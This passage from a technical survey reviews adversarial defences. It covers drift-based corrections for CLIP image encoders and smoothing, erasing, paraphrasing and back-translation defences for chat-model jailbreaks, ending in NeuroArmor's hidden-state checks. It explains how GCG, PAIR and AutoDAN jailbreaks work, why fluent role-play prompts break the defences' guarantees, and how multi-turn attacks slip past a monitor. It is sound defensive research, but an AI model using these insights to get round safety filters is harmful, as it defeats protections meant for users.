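They tested the gate with several corrections, including Xing and colleagues' counterattack and a 2025 method called AOM. AOM encodes ten noisy copies of the image, averages the results, and moves the original encoding towards the average and somewhat beyond it. The table gives average accuracy on the eight datasets, which include pets, flowers, cars, textures and satellite pictures. The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a limit of 4/255.

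| Correction | Applied to | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack | Every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Counterattack | Images with low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack | Images with high drift under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM | Every image | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| AOM | Images with high drift under strong noise | 72.9% | 72.6% |

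The strong-noise gate mainly benefits clean images: it sent under 10% of them for correction, compared with more than 25% for the weak-noise trigger. The gate also helped on ImageNet and four of its variants, where the average of clean and attacked accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2% for the counterattack and from 62.1% to 67.6% for AOM.

Malik, Naseer and Khan tuned the gate's noise level and threshold on the same eight datasets, using both attacked and clean images. A defender who has not seen the attack can't do this, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic. The ImageNet results are a better guide to how well the gate transfers.

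### Using drift to decide how strongly to correct

A gate only switches a correction on or off. The right amount of correction depends on the size of the attack, which the defender doesn't know. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, estimate it by measuring drift at two noise levels, d_low and d_high, and taking the relative increase:

r(x) = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

In the invented example above, r is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.2 for the clean image and (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 1.0 for the attacked one. False stability now helps the defender, because a low first measurement makes r larger. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 at the two levels.

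The correction works like AOM's, but the amount of noise in the ten copies varies with r:

σ(x) = 0.03 + 0.042 · r(x)

The example gives 0.038 for the clean image and 0.072 for the attacked one. The system averages the ten encodings into an anchor a(x) and moves the original encoding twice as far as the anchor:

f_out(x) = f(x) + 2 · (a(x) − f(x))

To find the two constants in the formula for σ, Malik, Aremu and colleagues attacked one dataset, Caltech256, at four strengths. They found the most effective noise level for each strength and fitted a straight line to the four points.

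The system uses a separate score, r + J, to decide whether to correct an image, and corrects it if the score is at least 0.7. J measures how much the label probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred and recoloured. It is an output consistency check, much like feature squeezing. J helps mainly with weak attacks, whose r often overlaps with that of clean images. Among images that CLIP originally classified correctly, adding J raised the share of clean images left uncorrected from 74.2% to 95.4%, and the share of 1/255 attacks detected from 85.2% to 93.2%.

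The next table shows average accuracy on 12 datasets under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. Defend-CLIP is an earlier 2026 method that uses r to switch a fixed-strength correction on or off.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Counterattack with weak-noise trigger | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
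| AOM on every image | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

The new correction accounts for most of the gain against strong attacks. When Malik, Aremu and colleagues kept Defend-CLIP's trigger but replaced its fixed correction with theirs, accuracy at 16/255 rose from 10.6% to 60.5%. Their correction also moves the encoding by 2 times its distance to the anchor instead of 1.2 times, so varying the noise may not explain the whole gain. On ImageNet and its four variants, ReACT-CLIP was 45.8% accurate on clean images and 41.3% to 43.0% accurate under attack.

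### Why these accuracy figures need caution

Some of the corrections were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. In the first results table, applying the counterattack to every image gave 70.9% accuracy on attacked images but only 21.3% on clean ones. An attack cannot add information about the picture, but it can reveal the correct label. The attacker computes a change that moves the image away from its true label, so a defence that reverses the change moves the image back towards that label.

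Malik, Aremu and colleagues found inflated results in earlier evaluations of AOM and Defend-CLIP, which had attacked every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassified. Reversing the attack could then give such an image its correct label for the first time, and the evaluation counted this as a successful defence. They call this problem label leakage. With strong corrections, measured accuracy under attack reached 85.3%, although CLIP's clean accuracy was 66.5%. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, label leakage inflated accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for 1/255 attacks and 4.5 for 4/255 attacks. When they applied the correction to the misclassified images without attacking them first, almost none changed to the right label.

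ReACT-CLIP and the methods it was compared with were therefore tested only on attacked images that CLIP had classified correctly before the attack. This removes the false credit, but the attack still pushes images away from their true labels, and the correction can exploit that.

An attacked image can look more stable than a clean one because the attacks are static. Malik, Naseer and Khan prepared their attacks against undefended CLIP, as did Malik, Aremu and colleagues. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy barely changes when the limit on pixel changes grows from 1/255 to 16/255, although a larger limit should give an attacker many more ways to succeed. This suggests that the attack is not aimed at the defence. The tests with 100-step attacks and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, have the same limitation because they also target CLIP alone.

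The closest evidence from adaptive attacks concerns the original counterattack. Xing and colleagues described how an attacker could include the counterattack in the search for an adversarial image, but did not report results. *ATAC* (2025), which introduces another correction for CLIP, tested informed attackers against both methods with a limit of 4/255. Both methods lost most of their robustness, though *ATAC* kept significantly more. Attacks designed to avoid triggering the correction were less effective than the alternatives, so an informed attacker may do better by letting the correction run and preparing for its effect. If so, a more accurate gate would not be enough.

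### Encoders trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify attacked images correctly by including them in its training. Malik, Naseer and Khan repeated their drift measurements on two CLIP models trained this way, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L. The crossover largely disappeared, and clean and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise level. Adding strong noise to the images also no longer improved accuracy under attack.

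This fits the idea of isolated pockets, since adversarial training teaches the encoder to give attacked and clean images similar encodings. It also means that a defender can't simply add the gate to a robust encoder as a second layer of protection. Attacks still succeed against these encoders. On the eight datasets, accuracy under attack was 25.9% for FARE and 49.9% for DeltaCLIP-L. An attacked image can therefore get the wrong label without drifting unusually. The most important thing to test about drift gating is whether an informed attacker could find such images for ordinary CLIP.

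Xing and colleagues partly worked around the problem. They found that adversarial training made encoders far less sensitive to small pixel changes, so they measured drift with the original CLIP encoder and used the adversarially trained one for the counterattack and classification. Under static attacks of 1/255, this raised FARE's average accuracy on their 16 datasets from 20.0% to 33.9%. Two other robust encoders gained only two to three percentage points.

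### Where in the network the drift grows

The noise tests cover only the end of the encoder. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) follows drift through all the layers of ordinary image classifiers. Liao and colleagues had already seen an attack's effect grow as it passes through a network, and Yun and colleagues asked whether it grows steadily or in jumps.

They compared each clean image x with an altered version x′. At layer k, the drift is

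dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

where zₖ is the hidden state and Dₖ is how many numbers it contains. Dividing by Dₖ makes layers of different sizes comparable. The amplification between one layer and the next is

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If drift at four successive layers is 0.010, 0.012, 0.096 and 0.106, the amplifications are 1.2, 8.0 and 1.1. The middle step accounts for 8.0 of the total of 10.3, or 78%.

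The researchers used random crops, horizontal flips and random noise to set an upper bound on normal amplification at each step. They tested four networks on each of three datasets. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. For attacked images, the largest amplification made up 70% of the total, so the growth was concentrated in a few steps.

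A defender doesn't have the clean image, so Yun and colleagues built two scores that need only the suspicious image and extra components trained on clean images.

**Recovery testing** uses small networks that reconstruct the hidden states of earlier layers from that of the last layer before the output. They learn how the layers of clean images normally fit together, so a sudden shift between layers should cause a large reconstruction error. The score is

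RT = (log m − H) × log(average error)

where m is the number of reconstructed layers and H is the entropy of the errors, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If every layer has the same error, H equals log m and the score is zero. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

**Logit-layer testing** covers the final step, from the last hidden state to the label. It applies up to six slight alterations to the image. The researchers trained these alterations to change the hidden states of clean images while keeping their labels stable. The score rises when the output changes a lot compared with the hidden states, and when the classifier's confidence in the label was already low.

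The combined score, RLT, converts each of the two results to a position on a bell curve fitted to clean images, then adds the squares of those positions. Squaring makes an unusually low result count as much as an unusually high one, so the detector doesn't depend on attacked images always deviating in the same direction, an assumption that fails in the noise tests.

Yun and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. RLT's AUC against static attacks on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% for the fast gradient sign method, nearly 100% for AutoAttack and 96.0% for Square Attack, which works by trial and error. On ImageNet, its AUC was 97.6% for the fast gradient sign method, nearly 100% for projected gradient descent and 91.2% for Carlini and Wagner's method.

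Adaptive attacks were much more successful. Yun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label and the detector missed it. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5% and a pixel limit of 8/255, an attack designed to lower the RLT score as well as cause a wrong label failed on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. At a false positive rate of 50%, the attack failed on 69% to 75% of them, but a detector that rejects half of all clean images has little practical use.

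The detector did make the attacker's task harder. For 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the pixel changes that promoted a wrong label conflicted with those that lowered the recovery score. Unlike the drift gate, RLT also worked alongside an adversarially trained classifier. Together they withstood about 93% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate, although the classifier alone would have stopped some of them. Yun and colleagues say the detector still needs testing against stronger attacks, including repeated attempts from different starting points.

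## What can altered and paraphrased copies of a prompt guarantee?

Several defences for chat models make altered copies of a prompt and compare or combine the model's answers to them, without reading its hidden states. Unlike the image defences above, some have a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers every attack that meets its conditions, even one written by someone who knows the defence. Its value depends on whether real attacks meet those conditions.

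Most tests use three automated attacks. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches for a suffix, a string of odd characters added to the end of a harmful request, that makes the model comply. PAIR uses a second language model to write a fluent prompt, read the target's reply and revise the prompt. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and evolves them through many small variations. A GCG suffix depends on its exact characters, while PAIR's prompts mostly work through their meaning, for example by placing the request inside a story.

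### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG suffixes are fragile: a few random typing errors usually stop them from working. Their defence applies smoothing, which means running a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combining the answers. It has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically ten.
2. In each copy, change a share q of the characters at random, for example 10%. The defence can insert new characters, swap existing ones for others, or overwrite a continuous patch.
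3. Run the model once on each copy.
4. Have a judge, which can be a list of refusal phrases or another model, label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where the suffix starts.

GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against an undefended Vicuna, an open chat model with little safety training, and on 51% against Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used character swaps and more than six copies.

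The guarantee assumes that the attack suffix is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works if fewer do. A defender who knows k and the lengths of the prompt and suffix can then calculate α, the probability that a single altered copy resists the attack. This is the probability that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix.

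The Llama 2 attack prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, α is then about 0.78. Changing 5% alters only eight characters, and all eight would have to be in the suffix, so α falls below 0.01.

The vote then turns α into the probability that the whole defence resists:

P(resist) = Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to t = N

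Here t is the number of copies that resist, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, at least three must resist. If each does so with probability 0.8, the total is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If each copy resists with probability 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.16. Voting therefore improves a defence that works on most copies and weakens one that doesn't. Adding copies makes both effects larger, and with eleven copies the two results are about 0.99 and 0.08.

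The defender can't check k-instability for a prompt that has just arrived, and real attacks rarely stop working at one exact number of changed characters. Robey and colleagues present k-instability as a simplifying assumption, and their measurements on GCG suffixes support it. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts have no such suffix. It cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, although the drop on GPT-3.5 was larger, from 76% to 12%.

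Randomly changing characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of characters overwritten. With heavier changes, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. GCG uses gradients to choose which token to replace next, but SmoothLLM's random changes and vote leave it without a gradient. They therefore built a substitute for the defence that changes tokens instead of characters, searched for suffixes that worked on average across its altered copies, and tried them on the real SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no more successful than ones made for the undefended model. This is useful evidence about GCG, but it doesn't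 cover attackers who write fluent prompts, since they need no gradients and can revise their prompts by querying the defended model.

### Erase-and-Check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) delete parts of the prompt instead of changing them at random. Their defence, Erase-and-Check, uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels text as safe or harmful. In its simplest form, the defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, removing up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defence blocks the prompt.

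Suppose an attacker adds a three-token suffix to a harmful request. Once the defence has erased three tokens, what remains is exactly the original request. The attacker's choice of tokens no longer matters, because they are gone. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the defence must block the attacked version too. For any suffix of up to d tokens,

detection rate on attacked prompts ≥ the filter's detection rate on clean harmful prompts

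This is a rare case in which a defence recovers the true clean prompt as its reference. The defender doesn't know which version is clean and only needs it to be among those checked.

The guarantee also simplifies testing, because the filter only needs to be measured on clean harmful prompts. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier, detected all 120 of its test prompts after training on similar ones. Without the erasing step, an adapted version of GCG reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens.

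Kumar and colleagues extend the method to attacks that insert one block of text anywhere in the prompt or scatter separate tokens through it, but these require checking many more shortened versions of the prompt. For a 30-token prompt and a limit of six tokens, the defence has to check six versions for a suffix, 165 for an inserted block and 768,211 for scattered tokens. In their tests, the small filter took about 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. Checking a random 30% of the suffix versions still caught over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter, but the guarantee no longer holds when some versions are skipped.

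Every extra version is also another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts and its errors were independent, checking a prompt and 20 shortened versions would give a false alarm 19% of the time. In practice, the versions resemble each other, so the errors overlap and the rate would be lower. Kumar and colleagues found that the suffix form let through at least 97% of 520 safe prompts they had generated with ChatGPT. Later tests on other instructions found much larger losses.

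### Paraphrasing

Random edits damage ordinary prompts because they are made without regard to meaning. A paraphrase should keep the request while changing the wording. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a harmless prompt that asks for a review of the film *The Social Network*, in English and entirely in lower case. Vicuna summarizes it as a request for a detailed review in lower case. The summary replaces the original sentences, and would probably also have removed any suffix that depended on their exact characters. But it leaves out the requirement to write in English, so even a sensible paraphrase can lose part of what the user wanted.

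Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts with GCG suffixes and sent the results to three open models:

| Model | Attack success without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing | Harmful request with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed the suffix, so each model responded roughly as it does to a plainly worded request (last column). This protects Vicuna, which refuses nearly all plain requests, but does little for Alpaca, which answers nearly all of them. Paraphrasing also reduced scores on ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco.

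An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can attack it too. Jain and colleagues used GCG's search method to find an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser return a chosen ten-token attack string exactly. The attack required full access to the paraphraser, and they expect it to be much harder without that access.

Paraphrasing can even preserve a GCG suffix's effect by translating it into ordinary language. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, the suffix disappeared in 17 cases and became a readable instruction in the other 83, such as a request to answer in the form of a poem, a software test or Korean. Human readers who saw one of the model's answers and two of these paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some apparently meaningless suffixes therefore work partly through meaning, which a faithful paraphrase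 will keep.

### Back-translation

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, build the reference from the model's answer instead of the prompt:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. If it refuses, stop there.
2. Show only the answer to a second model and ask it to guess the request.
3. Run the first model on the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, refuse the original prompt too. Otherwise, return the original answer.

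In one example, a prompt generated by the PAIR attack tells the model to play a criminal mastermind planning a heist and specifies how to begin the reply. A paraphrase keeps the role and the instruction, and the model complies. Back-translation reduces the prompt to a short request to steal from a high-value target, which the model refuses. Because back-translation guesses the request from the model's answer, which the attacker controls only indirectly, the story is less likely to carry over into the guessed request.

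A wrong guess could cause a false refusal. To reduce this risk, the defence measures how likely the original answer would be if the guessed request were the prompt, and ignores the guess if that likelihood is too low. On Vicuna, the defence lowered the rating of answers to ordinary prompts from 6.80 to 6.34 out of ten, and took about twice as long as the undefended model.

Wang, Bai and colleagues ran PAIR in a static test, where it prepared its prompts against the undefended model, and an adaptive test, where it could query the defended system and revise its prompts in response. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests, so two percentage points correspond to one request.

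| Defence | Vicuna, static | Vicuna, adaptive | Llama 2, static | Llama 2, adaptive | GPT-3.5, static | GPT-3.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | 36% | – | 64% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 24% | 98% | 2% | 18% | 30% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 20% | 96% | 10% | 46% | 22% | 36% |
| Back-translation | 6% | 44% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 24% |

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing stopped most static attacks but almost no adaptive ones. PAIR works by revising a fluent prompt until it survives the alterations, which requires no detailed knowledge of the defences. Back-translation did at least as well as both defences in every test, but it still let through 44% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. SmoothLLM's own adaptive test covered only suffixes, so it did not measure this weakness to fluent prompts.

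Back-translation has no formal guarantee. It needs a model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests and a second model that can identify the request from the answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that the second model could fail to do this if the answer is written in code. They did not test adaptive versions of GCG or AutoDAN.

### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues' semantic smoothing makes several rewritten copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority vote. It uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting.

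The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling breaks up a GCG suffix but leaves a well-written role-play unchanged. A summary may drop the story around a harmful request, but it may also drop details that an ordinary user needs. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small selector to choose the rewrites, rewarding it when the model refused attacks and answered harmless prompts correctly. The selector learned to choose summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and spelling and tense changes more often for ordinary prompts.

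The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to ordinary prompts over those of an older model.

| Defence | GCG, static | PAIR, static | AutoDAN, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 58.7% |
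| Single paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 72.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% | 62.8% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 63.1% |
| Semantic smoothing with selector | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 84.4% |

The selector's main advantage is that it preserves the quality of ordinary answers. Summaries alone gave nearly as much protection but made ordinary answers much worse. Erase-and-Check blocked more of the static attacks, but it also made the model much less useful to ordinary users.

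The static and adaptive columns are hard to compare directly because, without a defence, PAIR succeeded on all 50 requests in the static test but on only 76% in the adaptive test. Semantic smoothing reduced PAIR's success rate to 20% of its undefended level in the static test and about 45% in the adaptive one. Some of the protection in the static columns may not come from the rewriting, because a prompt that PAIR keeps after it works once may fail by chance on a second attempt.

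### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined SmoothLLM's random edits with semantic smoothing's rewrites. Their defence has four steps:

1. **Disrupt** N copies of the prompt by randomly changing characters or words.
2. **Rectify** each copy with one of the seven rewrites, to restore it to normal text.
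3. Run the model on each copy and label each answer as an acceptance or a refusal.
4. Take a vote. If most answers are acceptances, answer the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

The first step is meant to break the attack, and the second to repair the damage to the request. Answering the original prompt protects ordinary users from the loss of small details in the rewrites, such as the instruction about English in the film example.

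The guarantee applies to any defence that votes in this way. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy. For the vote to refuse with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies and a target of 95% (ε = 0.05), α must be at least about 0.89. The formula needs at least six copies to guarantee anything at that target, because with five α would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A direct calculation shows that an α of 0.7 is enough for ten copies if a five-to-five tie counts as a refusal, although Lin, Niu and colleagues describe the bound as tight.

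The theorem leaves open whether α is high enough for any particular attack. To connect α with the amount of disruption, they assume that refusals start from zero and rise at a certain minimum rate, L, as the share of altered text q increases:

α ≥ L · q

The paper calls L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant normally sets a maximum rate of change, and this argument requires a minimum rate. Assuming a minimum is plausible for a suffix that fails after a few edits. If a model still understands the story despite the errors, however, more disruption may barely raise α, and the required q becomes impossibly large.

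Their own measurements show this difference. They compared types of disruption using ten copies of the prompt, each with 10% changed. Swapping characters reduced GCG's success rate from 95% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 98% to 72%. Replacing whole words instead reduced PAIR's success rate to 50%.

They also ran PAIR against the defended systems. Each cell below gives the static success rate followed by the adaptive one, except in the last column, which gives Vicuna's accuracy on ordinary instructions. That accuracy was 38.1% without a defence.

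| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 | Ordinary instructions, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing with selector | 22% → 28% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify with selector | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 6% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% | 19.3% |

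Erase-and-Check stopped adaptive attacks at least as well as Disrupt-and-Rectify on every model. But it halves the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions, which Disrupt-and-Rectify nearly preserves.

The small differences between static and adaptive results may understate how well a more persistent attacker could do against Disrupt-and-Rectify. Adaptive PAIR beat SmoothLLM on Vicuna 60% of the time here, but 98% of the time in the test by Wang, Bai and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of Vicuna, and PAIR's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets and how the judge defines success. Lin, Niu and colleagues did not try an adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack. In static tests, AutoDAN-Turbo beat their defence more often than PAIR did on three of the four models, and it succeeded on 38% of requests against the defended Vicuna.

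### The August 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested what happens when an attack doesn't meet the conditions a defence assumes. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts are all in fluent language and use devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The audit covered six defences and six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and produced 13,800 records. A safety classifier labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

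The audit included three defences not described above. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each copy, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote. Perplexity filtering blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of odd characters. A sequential monitor checks a conversation after every turn and stops it when the accumulated evidence of harmful intent becomes too strong.

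Pratap and colleagues identified the assumption behind each defence and, before looking at the results, wrote down what they should see if fluent attacks violated it:

| Defence | Assumption | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A few character changes break the attack | The vote follows the undefended model | Average success 15.2%, against 13.3% without a defence |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes a clean harmful request | Deleting more makes no difference | 13.2% at all three depths |
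| Self-denoised smoothing | Filling the gaps removes the attack | The model rebuilds the attack | 10.7%, with one model much safer and another apparently worse |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewriting breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | The harmful meaning survives | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | Attacks look improbable | Few or no detections | No detections in 3,000 records |
| Sequential monitor | Evidence of harm builds up during the attack | Few alarms, or late ones | 12.1% of successful attacks detected |

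The averages hide large differences between the models. The next table gives the success rates for attacks in a single prompt.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
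| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, so no defence could improve their results. The evidence about protection therefore comes almost entirely from Phi-4 and Granite, and neither was safe under any of the defences. Self-denoised smoothing gave the clearest improvement, halving the attack success rate on Granite. On Phi-4, attacks succeeded more often with it than with no defence, although that difference could be due to chance.

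SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing fit the predictions best. Swapping 10% of the characters in a role-play prompt leaves its story readable, and a faithful rewrite is meant to preserve the story. With semantic smoothing, 192 of 1,200 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Each prompt tended to succeed on nearly all of its rewritten copies or fail on nearly all of them, so voting across the copies could correct little.

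The Erase-and-Check result is less clear. Deleting an average of 40, 118 or 198 tokens gave the same success rate, as predicted. In 283 records, every shortened copy of the prompt was unsafe, but Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one flagged copy is enough to block a prompt, so the audited version of the defence appears to differ from the published one.

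The audit also reports that defences can make models less safe, because attacks succeeded more often than on the undefended model in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. The defences can't have caused some of these increases, because Erase-and-Check and perplexity filtering only block prompts and so cannot make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check probably reflects random variation between runs or the test setup. That makes smaller changes elsewhere hard to interpret.

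The largest increase, from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, has a more plausible explanation, since typing errors might disturb the patterns that a model has learned to refuse. The increase was statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but we would expect one or two such results by chance in 30 comparisons. Some support comes from Wang, Bai and colleagues, who found that SmoothLLM and paraphrasing both did worse than no defence against one handwritten jailbreak, known as John.

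To test the sequential monitor, Pratap and colleagues spread each attack over four turns. Attacks succeeded in 42.1% of the 6,000 conversations, and in 75.7% of those with DeepSeek, which had refused all the single prompts. The monitor detected 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks and raised false alarms in 15.1% of the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues chose their own rule for adding up evidence across turns because the published monitor doesn't specify one. They report no success rate for these attacks without the monitor, so the audit can't show how much the monitor helped.

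The audit used prompts that were already public, and nobody adapted them to beat a particular defence. The failures on Phi-4 and Granite therefore took no special knowledge or effort to produce, but the zeros for the other models are little evidence of how those models would withstand a determined attacker.

### When a fluent jailbreak breaks the guarantee

SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only to attacks that a few character changes will break. In a role-play several hundred words long, no small set of characters is essential to the attack. Then k is larger than the number of changes the defence makes, so α is close to zero and the formula gives no useful guarantee. Raising q until the story becomes unreadable would make ordinary prompts unreadable too.

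Erase-and-Check's guarantee requires the clean harmful request to appear, word for word, among the shortened versions of the prompt. This can happen even when the attack is fluent. If an attacker puts a persona in front of an unchanged request, the version of the defence that covers inserted blocks can delete the persona and recover the request. But the prompts in the audit averaged about 400 tokens, and removing every possible block of up to 350 tokens from a prompt of that length would take nearly 79,000 checks, each of which could raise a false alarm. If the attacker instead works the request into a story, so that a character explains how the villain did it, no deletion will restore the original request, and the guarantee doesn't apply whatever the maximum block length.

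Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing needs the model to refuse well over half of the altered copies. This condition can hold even for a fluent jailbreak with no suffix, for example when a summary removes the story and leaves a request that the model recognises as harmful. It fails when the rewrites keep whatever made the model comply with the original prompt. A defender can measure α on known attacks, but an adaptive attacker will look for a prompt with a low α.

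Paraphrasing, back-translation and semantic smoothing offer no formal guarantee. All three depend on the model refusing the request once it is reworded, so they fail when it doesn't, as happened with Alpaca. Comparing hidden states across the reworded prompts could give a defender evidence beyond the model's decision to answer or refuse.

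## Can a prompt's hidden state be checked against safe rewrites of it?

Before a model answers a prompt, NeuroArmor, which Lin and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how far the prompt's hidden state is from those of three safe rewrites. If the gap is too large, the system changes the prompt's hidden state.

### Building the rewrites

Lin and colleagues prepared rewrites that keep a prompt's topic but drop its harmful request. They reduced a collection of training jailbreaks to 1,725 distinct topics, wrote a short summary of each, and put each summary into three fixed templates. The templates ask for an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why a model should refuse, and a lawful alternative.

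When a new prompt arrives, the system looks for a match among the stored topics. In the main test, only 18% of prompts had an exact match. For the others, the system takes the first 220 characters of the prompt and searches for words such as "malware", "weapon" and "bypass". If it finds one, it uses three templates about risk and refusal. Otherwise, it uses templates for a harmless paraphrase, a short direct answer and a request for clarification.

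Most rewrites are therefore simple templates filled in by rule. This is fast and repeatable, but 220 characters is only about 40 words. A long role-play may not reach its harmful request by then, so the rewrites may cover only the opening of the story. A harmful prompt with none of the listed words also gets the helpful templates, which may stay closer to the original request than the risk templates would.

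### Measuring the gap

All the measurements use the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. Lin and colleagues compute the safety direction v from pairs of harmful and safe prompts and scale it to length 1. The position of a prompt x along this direction is

c(x) = h(x) · v

The detector then calculates three features:

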